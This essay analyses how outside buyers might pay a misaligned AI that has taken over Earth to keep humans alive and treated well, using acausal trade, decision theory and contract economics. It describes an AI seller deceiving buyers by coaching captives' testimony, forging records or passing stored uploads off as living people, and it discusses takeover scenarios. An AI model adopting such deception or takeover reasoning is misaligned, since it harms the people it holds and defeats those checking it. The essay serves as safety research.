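# Verifying the welfare of captives when buyer and seller cannot observe each other

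## Who would pay to have captives kept, and what separates buyer from seller

Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often discuss a takeover, in which a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from what its makers intended, gains effective control of the Earth. Most ask whether humans would survive. A few have argued that humans might survive because an outside party that cares about them could offer the AI something it wants in exchange for keeping them alive. The AI might agree even if it cares nothing for people, just as a kennel owner feeds dogs he isn't fond of because their owners pay him.

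The buyer is the party that pays. The seller is the AI that holds the human captives and decides how they live. The captives may have living bodies or be uploads, which are minds run as computer programs from brain scans. They have no part in the contract, cannot refuse it, and can complain to the buyer only if the seller lets them.

The buyer has to pay in something the seller values. If the seller were an AI that wants only to make paperclips, the stock example in this literature, the buyer would have to offer paperclips or matter to make them from. The payment need not be large. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), estimates that sparing humans would probably take well under a billionth of the resources a conquering AI could eventually reach.

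### The possible buyers

Greenblatt's candidate buyers include aliens the AI meets later, humans in other branches of the universe, and beings who simulate worlds like ours.

Selling captives to aliens depends on the fewest philosophical assumptions. An AI spreading out from Earth may, after many millions of years, meet an advanced civilisation that pities humans. The AI could hand over living people, or stored brain scans from which the aliens could restore them, and collect payment on the spot. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined buyers with a motive other than pity, "Weird Curious Zookeepers" whose interest in humans would be intellectual.

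Whether human buyers exist in other branches of the universe depends on physics. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that all the possible outcomes of a quantum measurement in some sense occur, and the modern version of his theory describes a universe that keeps branching into countless parallel worlds, some almost identical to ours. Blackshaw and Franklin report in an encyclopedia chapter that the theory is not a fringe view, though critics call it extravagant. If it is true, there may be branches in which humans built an AI that did what they wanted and then settled a large part of the cosmos. Those humans could have the resources to help people in the branches where humans lost.

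In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposes bargaining for humanity's survival because he does not want his friends and their children to die, in this branch or in another. His plan, which uses simulated takeovers, offers an AI ten planets for sparing one. He admits that a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of welfare, would think this a bad deal, since ten planets could hold more happy lives than the one Earth it saves. The deal looks better to anyone whose values have diminishing returns. For a civilisation that owns whole galaxies, the last ten planets may add very little, while rescuing another Earth may still matter a lot.

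Simulators, the strangest of the three buyers, would be running our world as a computer program and watching what the AI does after it takes over. An AI that thinks this is possible might treat humans decently in the hope of a reward from outside the program. Even if its world is real and no reward will come, its uncertainty could keep the captives alive. The simulators might be human survivors from another branch, as Matolcsi imagines them.

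### Delay, and separation that no signal can cross

Buyer and seller can be separated in two different ways. In causal separation, signals still pass between them, but distance or delay makes them late. If the buyer lives a thousand light years from Earth, a report on the captives takes a thousand years to arrive, and a complaint about it takes another thousand to get back. Uploads that run a hundred times faster than a living brain would experience those two thousand years as two hundred thousand. The buyer can still hold back payment until a report arrives, or send an inspector, as buyers ordinarily do.

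Acausal separation means that no signal can ever pass between buyer and seller. Suppose that a single quantum event tips the training of a powerful AI, so that in one branch the AI turns out as its makers hoped and in another it seizes power. The humans in the first branch can work out that the second probably exists, and can estimate what sort of AI won there and what it might want, but they can never observe it. The same is true of two civilisations so far apart that, because space is expanding, light from one will never reach the other.

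The distinction is less clear for the aliens. They and the AI will one day be able to trade goods across a border, but the AI has to decide what to do with humans long before then, when it can only predict whether any aliens exist and what they would pay for. By the time they meet, the treatment the aliens want to pay for may have happened millions of years earlier.

### Trade without contact

*Gems from the Wiki: Acausal Trade*, by Joshua Fox and other contributors, explains acausal trade, a proposed form of trade in which two agents each work out what the other would want and provide it. Both end up better off, although neither can contact the other or even has direct evidence that the other exists.

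The idea grew out of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. A player earns more by defecting in either case, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both reason this way earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

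*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example in which the players are two AIs with identical source code. Neither can influence the other, but each has strong evidence of what the other will do, because both are running the same program on the same problem. It is therefore very unlikely that one cooperates and the other defects, so each is in effect choosing between a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

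The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. In his example, which Fox recounts, twenty strangers may each ask for a billion dollars, and the money is paid only if exactly one asks. Since they all reason alike, nobody collects if they settle on a definite yes or no. Each should therefore ask with a probability of one in twenty, which gives about a 38 per cent chance that somebody collects.

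Acausal trade does not require the players to resemble each other. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) pictures agents in separate rooms. Each acts only in its own room, will never meet the others, is unsure that they exist and may not know what they want. Each can still give up some of what it values to make something an agent in another room would value. Treutlein notes that pursuing a goal in one universe may bring diminishing returns, so agents who also care about other universes can all do better if each pursues a mixture of everyone's goals. For example, a paperclip-making AI might set aside one planet for humans while rich humans elsewhere set aside ten for paperclips.

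The seller must think it likely enough that a buyer exists, wants humans alive and will offer something the seller values in return. It must also care about things it will never observe, since an AI that wants paperclips only in its own branch gains nothing from paperclips made in another. The buyer must guess that such sellers exist and what they would accept. Above all, for this to be a trade rather than a pair of gifts, each must believe that the other can predict it well enough that different conduct would have produced a different prediction.

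Fox stresses that in a truly acausal trade neither side can count on reputation, retaliation or an outside enforcer. A seller might intend to cooperate and then, at the last moment, keep the planet for itself. The standard answer is that a good enough predictor would have foreseen this and not paid, so the safeguard is only as reliable as the buyer's predictions. The buyer need not run a full copy of the seller to make them. *acausal normalcy*, an essay on how separated parties might reason about each other, points out that written arguments or formal proofs serve the same purpose with far less computation, since a simulation of someone who is simulating you can go on without end.

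Whether a seller is persuaded by this depends on its decision theory, its rule for choosing among acts. An AI that follows causal decision theory considers only what its act causes. Sparing humans in this branch has no effect on whether a distant buyer in another branch pays, so the AI does not spare them. An AI that follows evidential decision theory considers what its act would be evidence for, and sparing humans is evidence that a competent buyer predicted this and paid. An AI that follows functional decision theory reaches a similar conclusion because it chooses as if it were settling what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in the mind of anyone predicting it.

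Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) discusses cooperation between agents who cannot interact. Causal reasoners will not cooperate in such cases, so cooperating with them is foolish. Two evidential reasoners could cooperate if each thinks they will probably reach the same decision. A buyer in another branch therefore has to know how the seller of captives reasons as well as what it wants.

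A causal reasoner may still have buyers. It can sell to aliens it expects to meet, because keeping humans alive causes it to have humans to sell. Simulators can also influence it, because if it lives in a simulation, its good conduct there causes the reward. Greenblatt mentions simulations as a way to deal with AIs that acausal arguments would not persuade.

### How likely the bargain is

In the notes, Greenblatt estimates that, given a takeover, there is a 25 per cent chance that humans go extinct, and expects about half of all living people to die. These estimates rest on a guess that there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Together, these give roughly a 70 per cent chance that a motive exists and is sufficient. The motive could be the AI's own mild kindness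 or payment from outside. When a commenter asked about the balance between the two, Greenblatt answered "Maybe 60% trade, 40% intrinsic", and added a shrug.

So much of the optimism depends on outside payment. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would be enough of a motive, provided that the AI cares about acausal trade and that nobody else pays more for some other outcome. The commenter who brought up zookeepers doubted the second condition, because some bidders might prefer a pristine copy of humanity in storage to a living population. Taking every possible bidder into account, the commenter thought even a 10 per cent chance of straightforward survival through trade was too high. Greenblatt replied that it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something about as bad for humans as death.

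Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a misaligned AI to kill everyone, but in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) he agreed that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He counted this among the "galaxy-brained" reasons for hope, which he finds relatively implausible, and said he had not thought about it much. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky have since taken a harder line in the online supplement to their book on the subject, where *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* calls the death of everyone "overwhelmingly more likely" than such niche scenarios.

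Matolcsi raises more specific doubts about human buyers in other branches in order to answer them. One is that there may be almost no survivors to pay. If only 75 lucky quantum coin flips in a row could now avert humanity's failure, the surviving branches carry about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total weight, and everything the survivors own would hardly buy the losers a single star. Matolcsi does not believe the odds are nearly that bad. He adds that the survivors could have branched off two hundred years ago, when much less was settled, rather than today. Another doubt is that survivors would rather spend their wealth in their own branches.

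This second doubt seems weaker than the first. Greenblatt grants that most humans in other branches may have better uses for their resources, but a small minority spending their own could be enough, and Matolcsi has already volunteered. But a willing minority would not help if the surviving branches are as rare as Soares fears. Nothing in this exchange counts against the aliens, whose existence does not depend on how well humans handled AI.

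All these figures are judgements, because nobody has measured how often misaligned AIs spare their makers or encountered a buyer. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. In a comment on Soares's 2023 post, Greenblatt first gave even odds that an AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, then later lowered that to perhaps 20 per cent.

They are also only odds of survival. Greenblatt counts some fates short of death as death, such as an AI rewiring people's brains without their consent, but concedes in a footnote that living humans could suffer other things as bad as dying or worse. Paying for survival does nothing to prevent those. The seller has a reason to treat its captives well only if the payment depends on how they live, and the payment can depend on that only as far as the buyer can find it out or predict it. A buyer in another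 branch cannot observe the captives, and one a thousand light years away gets old news that the seller may have written. Either could pay for good lives and never learn that the captives were merely kept alive.

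## What a promise of good treatment has to specify

A buyer has to define good treatment before it can check whether captives receive it. Even in ordinary trade, people often cannot realistically spell out detailed terms in advance, according to *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of the work that won Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström that year's economics prize. In 1997 Hart and two colleagues applied this idea to private prisons. A government can easily specify how many prisoners a company must house, but much of what makes a prison decent or brutal is hard to put in a contract. A buyer of good treatment for captives has the same problem, with the added difficulty that it cannot visit the place where they are held.

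### What the buyer can see and what a court could confirm

Economists call a fact observable if the parties to a contract can tell whether it is true, and verifiable if a court could establish it. A homeowner and her builder may both know that he used cheap plaster. If she can't prove it to a judge, the quality of the plaster is observable but not verifiable, and a contract that makes his pay depend on it is hard to enforce.

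Dimitri (2018), in *A Characterization of Verifiability and Observability in Contracts*, uses a bet on the weather to illustrate what a court needs. One person owes the other a euro if it rains tomorrow and collects a euro if it snows. It rains, and the loser refuses to pay. A court learns that there was thunder, that the streets and almost everyone in them were wet, and that there was some sunlight. The court must conclude that it rained and base that conclusion on the right evidence, which excludes the sunlight. It must also be able to dismiss a case that should never have been brought, such as a claim that a very humid day counts as rain.

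Dimitri expresses the difference with two sets. T is the set of situations that can really occur, and C is the set the parties had in mind when they made the contract. The parties can observe correctly which part of their contract applies as long as everything in C is also in T, even if they overlooked some possibilities. A court can verify the contract only if C and T are identical. The contract divides C into groups and attaches one payment to each group. In Dimitri's example, a worker's effort is low or high and the output is 0 or 1, so there are four possible situations. If the wage depends only on output, a lazy worker who gets lucky falls into the same group as a hard worker who succeeds. Similarly, a contract that pays for living captives puts happy captives in the same group as those in agony.

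With no outside enforcer, the buyer of captives' welfare has to judge for itself whether the seller kept its promise. The buyer needs to imagine as wide a range of cases as a court would, though it doesn't owe anyone a written verdict. If it never considered that an AI might edit people's minds, the contract won't cover it when the AI does so. The seller must also be able to predict how the buyer would judge its conduct, or it has no reason to try to meet the buyer's standard.

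Plenty of trade on Earth already runs without judges. Malcomson (2010), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, recalls a 1963 study of American firms that ordered goods on printed forms and received acknowledgements printed with different terms, which nobody tried to reconcile. The firms expected to work things out because they did so much business together. In Malcomson's basic model of such dealings, the supplier chooses how good the product will be, no court can measure its quality, and the purchaser checks it with some fixed probability. The arrangement can last only if

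value of future dealings ≥ extra cost of good quality ÷ chance that the purchaser checks.

The value on the left is the discounted future gain to buyer and seller together from continuing to deal with each other rather than parting. If good quality costs 10 more than the worst and the buyer always checks, future dealings must be worth at least 10. If the buyer checks one time in ten, they must be worth at least 100. As the chance of a check approaches zero, the required value exceeds what any relationship is worth. The formula does not apply directly to a buyer in another branch, which has no repeat business to offer, but there too the buyer's own ability to check matters more than anything a hypothetical court could establish.

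Under one of Dimitri's definitions, a contract is verifiable if some device could check it in principle, however expensive the device. This is too loose for captives, because a perfect brain scanner in the AI's capital doesn't help a buyer who can't use it.

### Bodies, conduct and minds

A buyer might ask for three kinds of terms, which it could check in different ways. Physical terms concern the captives' bodies, and the simplest is a head count. Behavioural terms concern what the captives can do, such as move around, refuse an order or leave. Mental terms concern what they feel, for instance that they do not suffer.

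A promise to keep a certain number of people alive has to specify what counts as a living person. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that an AI with a very slight motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as uploads. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people only as uploads might use a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources, while preserving the Earth might use up to a billionth. A buyer who asks for "living humans" and accepts uploads may therefore be offering the same payment for treatments that differ a thousandfold in the resources they require.

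Freedom is harder to check than survival, because a captive who could leave but prefers to stay behaves much like one who has learned never to try. The buyer needs evidence of what happens when a captive does try, so one refusal that the seller tolerated may be more informative than a century of obedience.

Terms about suffering come closest to what a kind buyer cares about, but they are the hardest for it to check. The buyer can only infer a living person's pain from behaviour, brain state or what the person says. Nobody yet knows which computations amount to pain, so the buyer couldn't settle whether an upload is suffering even by inspecting the computer memory that holds everything in its mind.

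### Three theories of welfare and five hard cases

A kind buyer's concerns depend on its theory of welfare, which is its view of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers commonly group these theories into three families. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. According to desire theories, it goes well to the extent that people get what they want. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and freedom, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

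In everyday life these views usually agree, so a parent or a prison inspector rarely has to choose between them. An AI with complete control over its captives' bodies and minds could create lives that are good according to some of these views and bad according to others, or lives that satisfy the wording of a contract but aren't good according to any of them.

A contract that forbids suffering would allow the AI to scan everyone's brain, destroy the bodies and store the scans without ever running them. The stored people would feel nothing and do nothing, and few of them wanted this, so hardly anyone would call it a good life. Storage is also likely to take fewer resources than running the scans. A buyer who objects has to require that the scans run, and say how soon and for how long. Soares thinks "the AI kills us all" is still a fair description of destroying the bodies and storing the scans,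 even if the AI might later sell the scans to aliens.

The AI might keep people alive but rewire them to be content with whatever they get. A hedonist buyer would have to count this as good treatment that takes few resources to provide. A buyer who holds a desire theory must decide whose desires count, because the edited captives get everything they want only because the AI chose their wants, and they did not want this before the edit. A buyer with freedom on its list of objective goods can object, but it must then distinguish a free decision to stay from one the AI implanted.

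The AI could also manufacture happiness without editing, by putting each captive in a pod and stimulating the brain to produce constant pleasure. The pod is a cruder version of the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experience they like. The philosopher Robert Nozick described it in 1974 and expected his readers to refuse to plug in. If they would refuse, most of them want more than pleasant feelings. They want things a pod can't give them, such as having friends and raising children. A buyer who agrees that these things matter can't write its contract in terms of pleasure alone, even if it could measure pleasure perfectly.

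Copying raises a problem that no theory of welfare settles, because each assesses one life at a time. The AI might run one copy of an upload in comfort, put a thousand others to work or experiment on them, and still tell the buyer only true things about the comfortable copy. In a reply to Greenblatt's notes, Soares asked what death means if an AI sells copies of the same person several times, if a copy first runs billions of years later in an alien zoo, or if the aliens distort the mind before restoring it. He considered these questions a tangent, but a buyer would have to answer them in the terms of the deal. If two civilisations each pay for the same woman, it is unclear whether the AI has sold one life or two. The AI may also keep her file after delivery and sell it to someone with worse intentions.

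A buyer who cares about the woman, rather than about owning a happy copy of her, would want a term that covers every copy anyone ever runs. To check it, the buyer would have to know that no mistreated copy exists on any computer owned by the seller or by anyone the seller has sold to. Even proof of what one computer ran would not show what the others ran.

Asking the captives may not resolve these difficulties, because the AI decides what they know, what they fear and which of their messages leave the planet. It could train them with rewards and punishments to praise their treatment. A miserable captive who has learned to lie, an edited captive who is sincerely content and a free person who enjoys life might all send the same letter. Testimony helps the buyer only to the extent that captives would have said something different if they had been treated worse, and the seller has a strong incentive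 to make sure they wouldn't.

### One buyer's price list

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* contains the most explicit offer in this literature. Matolcsi states how much he would give an AI that had taken over a simulated world in which he could watch everything it did. The checks can be inferred from his wording.

| What the AI does | What Matolcsi would pay | What a buyer would have to check |
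|---|---|---|
| Leaves humans alone on Earth | 10 planets | That the AI interferes only to prevent disasters, and that neither it nor its successors will ever harm people |
| Kills people while taking over | A deduction in proportion to the number killed | How many people died, and which deaths the AI caused |
| Leaves only some of the population alive, permanently and in freedom | 2 planets | That these people survive, can live as they choose and will keep that freedom |
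| Kills everyone physically but runs them as uploads | 2 planets at most | That the uploads have experiences like those of living people |
| Also improves life on Earth | Up to 10 more planets | That the future buyer approves of the changes and the inhabitants don't really object |

The deduction for killing is the easiest term to apply, though the buyer would need to separate the AI's victims from people who died in the general chaos. With eight billion people on Earth, the AI would lose a planet for every 800 million it killed. The offer also promises two planets if any free population survives. Read literally, this means that an AI that has killed four-fifths of humanity is already down to two planets and loses nothing more by killing most of the rest. Matolcsi admits that the deduction would not restrain an AI that thought mass killing improved its chance of taking over.

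Matolcsi's main term is that the AI leave humans alone, so that people can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. To let the buyer pay without waiting that long, he proposes that the AI rewrite its own code so that it could never harm humans, and that the buyer's own superintelligent AIs check whether the commitment is sound. The buyer would then have to verify a program rather than a billion years of conduct, which helps only if the buyer can obtain the program and understand it.

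The line about uploads depends on qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as what pain is like. Matolcsi again leaves the test to superintelligent advisers. His own plan suggests that the buyer could not rely on behaviour, because he would prefer to fill the simulated worlds with beings that act like people and feel nothing, or with willing actors, provided that the AI does not notice. If a newly powerful AI could be wrong about whether the people around it have feelings, a distant buyer could be wrong about the AI's uploads. The wording also does not make the price depend on whether the uploads are happy. An upload with experiences similar to a living person's can feel, but it could be as wretched as some living people are.

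The improvements Matolcsi has in mind include ending animal suffering without bothering people too much and providing a pleasant simulated afterlife for those who consent to it. The inhabitants must not really disapprove of the changes, so the buyer has to know what they think, and coached testimony is again a risk. He reduces the guesswork by promising to defer largely to what he and other humans would have approved of in 2024. An AI on Earth could estimate that from old records without any contact with the buyer. Because the date is fixed, the AI also cannot change the standard by editing the people it holds now.

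### Can the buyer say what it wants?

Soares doubts that people could describe a good outcome precisely enough to bargain for one. He imagines a human trying to bargain with a paperclip-making AI, even just for diamonds. The human gives a short description in English, but the AI does not think in English, and many different things would fit the description. If the AI guesses, the human may get something almost worthless. A good future is much harder to describe than a diamond. Researchers call this the outer alignment problem, which is how to specify a goal such that an AI pursuing it would do what people actually want. Soares guesses that anyone who could solve it well enough to bargain could instead build an AI that was good to people in the first place.

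Giving the AI examples might not help either. Soares supposes that people label many cases as good or bad, and mislabel some bad cases because they look good. A clever AI could work out that the labels follow what people would call good and aim for that. In a contract for captives, it would then provide whatever treatment the buyer would approve of, including bad treatment that looks good.

He also worries that even aliens who want to rescue humans may not buy what humans would want for themselves on reflection. They might give everyone freedom and a budget of wishes, in a way that many people would not survive. Elsewhere he has pictured a simulated world where everyone immediately gets exactly what they wish for and most people soon go mad. A buyer with a simple desire theory of welfare would be paying for that outcome. Less kind aliens might pay to have people reshaped into the kind of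 creature the aliens prefer.

Matolcsi replies that his deal does not require a theory of the ideal life. He agrees that a request for the best possible future might be ill-defined, and that an AI trying to meet it might do something people wouldn't endorse. He asks only that the AI leave people on Earth, protect them from other AIs and similar catastrophes with as little interference as possible, and let a new generation grow up and have children. The AI must then predict what the buyer would reward. He thinks this is much like predicting which answers will earn a human's approval during training, and not an especially hard case of it.

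This seems right about the wording. An AI that took over the Earth would have seen how people live when nobody rules them, and could use that as a model without deciding between theories of welfare. It would still need some judgement, because Matolcsi also wants it to stop humanity from destroying itself, and an anxious or self-serving AI could decide that this requires a great deal of interference. Hart's approach to contracts with gaps is to settle who has the right to decide in cases the contract doesn't cover. Under "leave them alone", the captives hold most of that right, which is why a promise of autonomy can sometimes replace terms about welfare.

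Matolcsi's reply works less well when the buyer can see little, because an AI that predicts what will earn a reward aims at what the buyer can detect. In Matolcsi's simulations the buyer watches everything, so what he detects should be close to what he wants. Soares's alien buyers, who receive a shipload of people and a history written by the seller, might reward a convincing history. The reply also doesn't address the possibility that the aliens misunderstand what people need, in which case an AI that perfectly predicts what they will reward still gives people the wrong thing.

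### A stricter definition of being alive

Greenblatt's broad definition of death, in the notes on AI takeover, could serve as a stricter contract term than "alive". It counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent in a way they would consider about as bad as death, or so drastically that they become extremely different people with wildly different preferences. It also counts people uploaded without consent who would not accept the upload on reflection, including those who would reject it because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. It does not count people who agreed to be uploaded.

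A seller bound by this term could not collect payment for captives it had drastically rewired to approve of it. The term is strict because it depends on what the person would have accepted before the change, so the contentment that the editing produces cannot justify the editing. Consent must also be informed, which it is not if an AI persuades people to become uploads by lying about their life afterward. A buyer would therefore need to know what the AI told them.

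The definition does not rule out cruelty to captives whom the AI has neither edited nor uploaded. A buyer using it would therefore have to add a term about suffering, and another about freedom if the buyer thought freedom mattered for its own sake.

The buyer would also need to know what the captives were like before the takeover, or it couldn't tell whether they had been changed. Aliens would probably have to rely on records that the seller had kept and could have forged. Humans in a branch that split from the captives' branch only a few years earlier could judge much better, because many of the same people would be alive there, with the same memories up to the split, and could say which changes they would accept.

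## Why terms the buyer cannot check fall to the cheapest treatment

Suppose an AI that cares only about payment has promised to treat its captives well. It can keep the promise, or it can give them bare survival, the cheapest treatment under which they still count as alive. It has to weigh the certain saving from bare survival against the risk of losing the payment if the buyer discovers or predicts its choice.

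On average, either choice earns the seller its chance of payment times the payment, minus the cost of the treatment. Good treatment earns at least as much as bare survival if

payment gap × payment ≥ saving.

The payment gap is the chance of payment after good treatment minus the chance of payment after bare survival. Suppose good treatment costs 10, bare survival costs 1 and the payment is 30. Neglect then saves 9, so the gap must be at least 9 ÷ 30, or 0.3, for good treatment to earn as much as neglect. An AI that expects a 95 per cent chance of payment if it treats people well must therefore expect no more than a 65 per cent chance if it neglects them. If the chance after neglect is 80 per cent, good treatment earns an average of 18.5 after costs and neglect earns 23.

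A buyer who learns nothing about treatment pays the same for good treatment as for neglect. The gap between the two payments is then zero, and any saving from neglect is enough to make it the more profitable choice. Suppose good treatment costs the AI 10 and neglect costs it 1. If the AI is sure of receiving 30 either way, it keeps 20 by treating people well and 29 by neglecting them. If the buyer raises the payment to 3,000, the AI keeps 2,990 or 2,999, so it is still 9 better off with neglect.

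A buyer who expects the AI to neglect its captives, whatever the contract says, will not pay for good treatment. Suppose the buyer values well-treated captives at 40 and barely surviving ones at 5. At a price of 30, an honest deal would leave the buyer 10 better off and the AI 20. Because the buyer expects neglect, it will offer at most 5, and the AI will gain at most 4. The AI therefore loses when the buyer cannot check its conduct, and it might go to some trouble to become checkable.

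The chances in the condition are the seller's own estimates, so a secret method of detecting neglect, however good, has no influence on an AI that doesn't suspect the method exists. The gap is also zero for an AI that reasons causally and whose buyer is in another branch, however well the buyer predicts what the AI will do.

The AI must also expect enough payment to make keeping captives worthwhile. If it has a 30 per cent chance of payment after good treatment and none after neglect, the gap between the two chances is the required 0.3, but the average payment of 9 doesn't cover the cost of 10, so it would do better to keep no captives.

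### Three results about hidden quality

Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s. In 1979 Bengt Holmström analysed hidden action, or moral hazard, in which an employer sees a worker's output but not the effort, and output also depends on luck. A fixed wage gives the worker no reason to try, while a wage tied to output makes the worker bear the risk of bad luck. Holmström showed that the employer gains by also tying pay to any signal, even a noisy one, that gives information about effort beyond what output reveals.

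Even a garbled message from a captive would therefore be worth using if worse treatment would have changed it. But an AI seller that dislikes risk will ask for more money when the signals are weak, because it might treat everyone well and still not be paid.

In his 1970 paper on used cars, George Akerlof described a different problem, adverse selection, in which buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones. Suppose owners value their cars at anywhere from 0 to 2,000 dollars, spread evenly, and each car would be worth 50 percent more to a buyer. At a price of 1,000 dollars, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of 500 dollars to their owners and 750 to buyers, so nobody pays 1,000. The same is true at any other price above zero, so no cars are sold, even though each would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

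A civilisation that makes one offer to AIs in many branches could face the same difficulty. Some of these AIs might be scrupulous and would either treat captives well, at a cost of 10, or refuse the deal. The rest would provide only bare survival. If one in ten is scrupulous, the captives are worth 8.5 on average to a buyer with the values above. The buyer won't pay more than that, which is less than good treatment costs, so the scrupulous AIs refuse and only sellers whose captives it values at 5 remain. The problem matters less to a buyer that deals with a single AI holding every surviving human, since there is no better seller to drive out.

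In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying more for a measured task can draw effort away from an unmeasured one. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may stop teaching anything the test leaves out. A buyer that pays for every year a captive stays alive gives the AI a reason to prevent accidents and suicides. The AI might do this by sedating people or strapping them down, in which case a higher price for survival makes their lives worse.

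Holmström and Milgrom found that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage and reward neither task. This works for a teacher who would do some good teaching anyway, but an AI that cares only about payment would take the fixed wage and do nothing.

### What a prison contractor cuts

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a contractor who can cut costs without breaching the contract. The contractor puts effort e into finding savings and effort i into finding improvements. Relative to the basic service, effort e saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e), while effort i yields improvements worth β(i) after their cost. Each unit of effort costs the contractor one unit of money.

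Society does best when one more unit of effort of either kind produces exactly one unit of net benefit:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1.

The prime marks stand for the effect of a little more effort. A private contractor instead chooses

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1.

The contractor ignores the damage b because it keeps the savings while the government and the prisoners bear the harm. It gets only half the gain from an improvement because it must negotiate with the government for a reward, and they split the gain. The contractor therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little.

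A distant buyer of captives' welfare is in a worse position than this government. In the model, both parties can see quality, although they can't prove it in court. A buyer who can't see an improvement won't pay for it, so the one half becomes zero and a seller interested only in payment makes no improvements. Hart and colleagues also assume that a cut never destroys more value than it saves, though they concede that one can imagine exceptions, such as failing to train guards. Exceptions are easy to imagine with captives, since an AI could save a trivial amount of matter by switching off everyone's contact with other people.

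The model's alternative is a public prison, where the manager needs the government's permission for each cut. The manager then has to take the damage into account, but has weaker incentives to find savings or improvements. A buyer in another branch can't use this remedy because it can't put itself in charge of the captives.

The evidence from real prisons is thin. Private prisons in the United States were perhaps 10 per cent cheaper per prisoner, mainly because they paid guards less. In Tennessee, a state comparison over fifteen months counted 214 injuries to prisoners and staff at a private prison, compared with 21 and 51 at two public ones. Guards at the private prison used force 30 times, compared with 4 and 6 times at the public ones. The state discounted these figures because the prisons may have reported incidents differently. It rated all three highly. A survey of three women's prisons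 in New Mexico found better quality at the private one.

ESMOR won the contract to run a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, by underbidding a competitor, partly by planning to pay lower wages. It hired people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. The contract allowed this, but ESMOR also skimped on training, which the contract did not allow. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The buyer, the government, had officials working on the premises, but ESMOR had told its guards not to share information with them, so the government learned less than it was entitled to.

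### Is decent treatment nearly free?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that if an AI wanted something from humans, keeping them free and healthy would hardly ever be the most efficient way to get it. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that values a peculiar kind of symmetry that humans happen to have. It would clone the most symmetrical person, or engineer a better one, and store the copies in as little space as possible rather than let people run around.

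Factory farms mainly wanted eggs, and found that the cheapest way to get them was to keep hens in miserable conditions. Farmers also bred chickens for meat until some grew breasts so large that they couldn't walk. Farms face pressure to do better only because some people care about the chickens as well as the eggs. A buyer that pays for living humans but can't see how they live gives the seller a similar incentive to keep them alive as cheaply as possible.

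*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about humans who survive without power, rejects the comparison between such humans and farm animals. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of processes that extract something useful from them. A sufficiently advanced AI would have no use for humans, so it would have no such reason to make them suffer, and if it kept them at all, it could treat them well. This argument is good if the AI spares people out of mild kindness, but much weaker if it spares them for money, because the payment gives it a use for them and therefore a farmer's reason to economise on their treatment.

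Greenblatt replies that sparing people's bodies would take a billionth or less of the AI's resources. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* attributes most of this to a delay in the AI's industrial expansion, probably of less than a month and very likely of less than a year. It seems petty for an AI with so much to torment anyone to save so little.

Those amounts are tiny as fractions but not in absolute terms. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about four billion galaxies could be colonised, so a billionth would be about four galaxies. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes calculated that if the matter needed to support one living person were made into an ideal computer, it could do more in a second than all existing computers could do in about three billion years. An AI that wants computation might therefore regard a living body as a great waste of matter.

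If the seller cares only about payment, though, the saving has to be compared with the payment, so neither the fraction nor the absolute amount is enough on its own. Suppose that keeping living people takes a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, keeping them as uploads takes a trillionth, and a buyer offers two billionths for living people. By uploading everyone and passing them off as living, the AI saves 0.999 billionths. The required gap is 0.999 ÷ 2, or about one half. This is larger than the 0.3 in the earlier example, even though the AI has a billion times the resources that decent treatment requires.

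If both costs are a thousand times lower and the buyer cuts its price to match, the required gap is still one half. A buyer has reason to keep its price close to the cost, because whatever it overpays could have saved someone else. At a price of 1.1 billionths, the required gap rises to about 0.91. Greenblatt is probably right that decent treatment is cheap for the AI, which makes it much easier for a buyer to afford a generous price, but the low cost does not make honesty profitable if the price is also low.

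### When the seller still treats captives well

The AI's wealth does matter if it cares slightly about the captives. Suppose it would give up some amount of its own resources, unpaid, for them to live well. This amount adds to the left-hand side of the condition:

payment gap × payment + care ≥ saving.

If the AI's care is worth 4 in the first example, the gap only has to reach 5 ÷ 30, or about 0.17. If it is worth 9, the buyer needs no evidence. Economists have found that people sometimes behave this way too, in experiments on goods whose quality buyers never learn.

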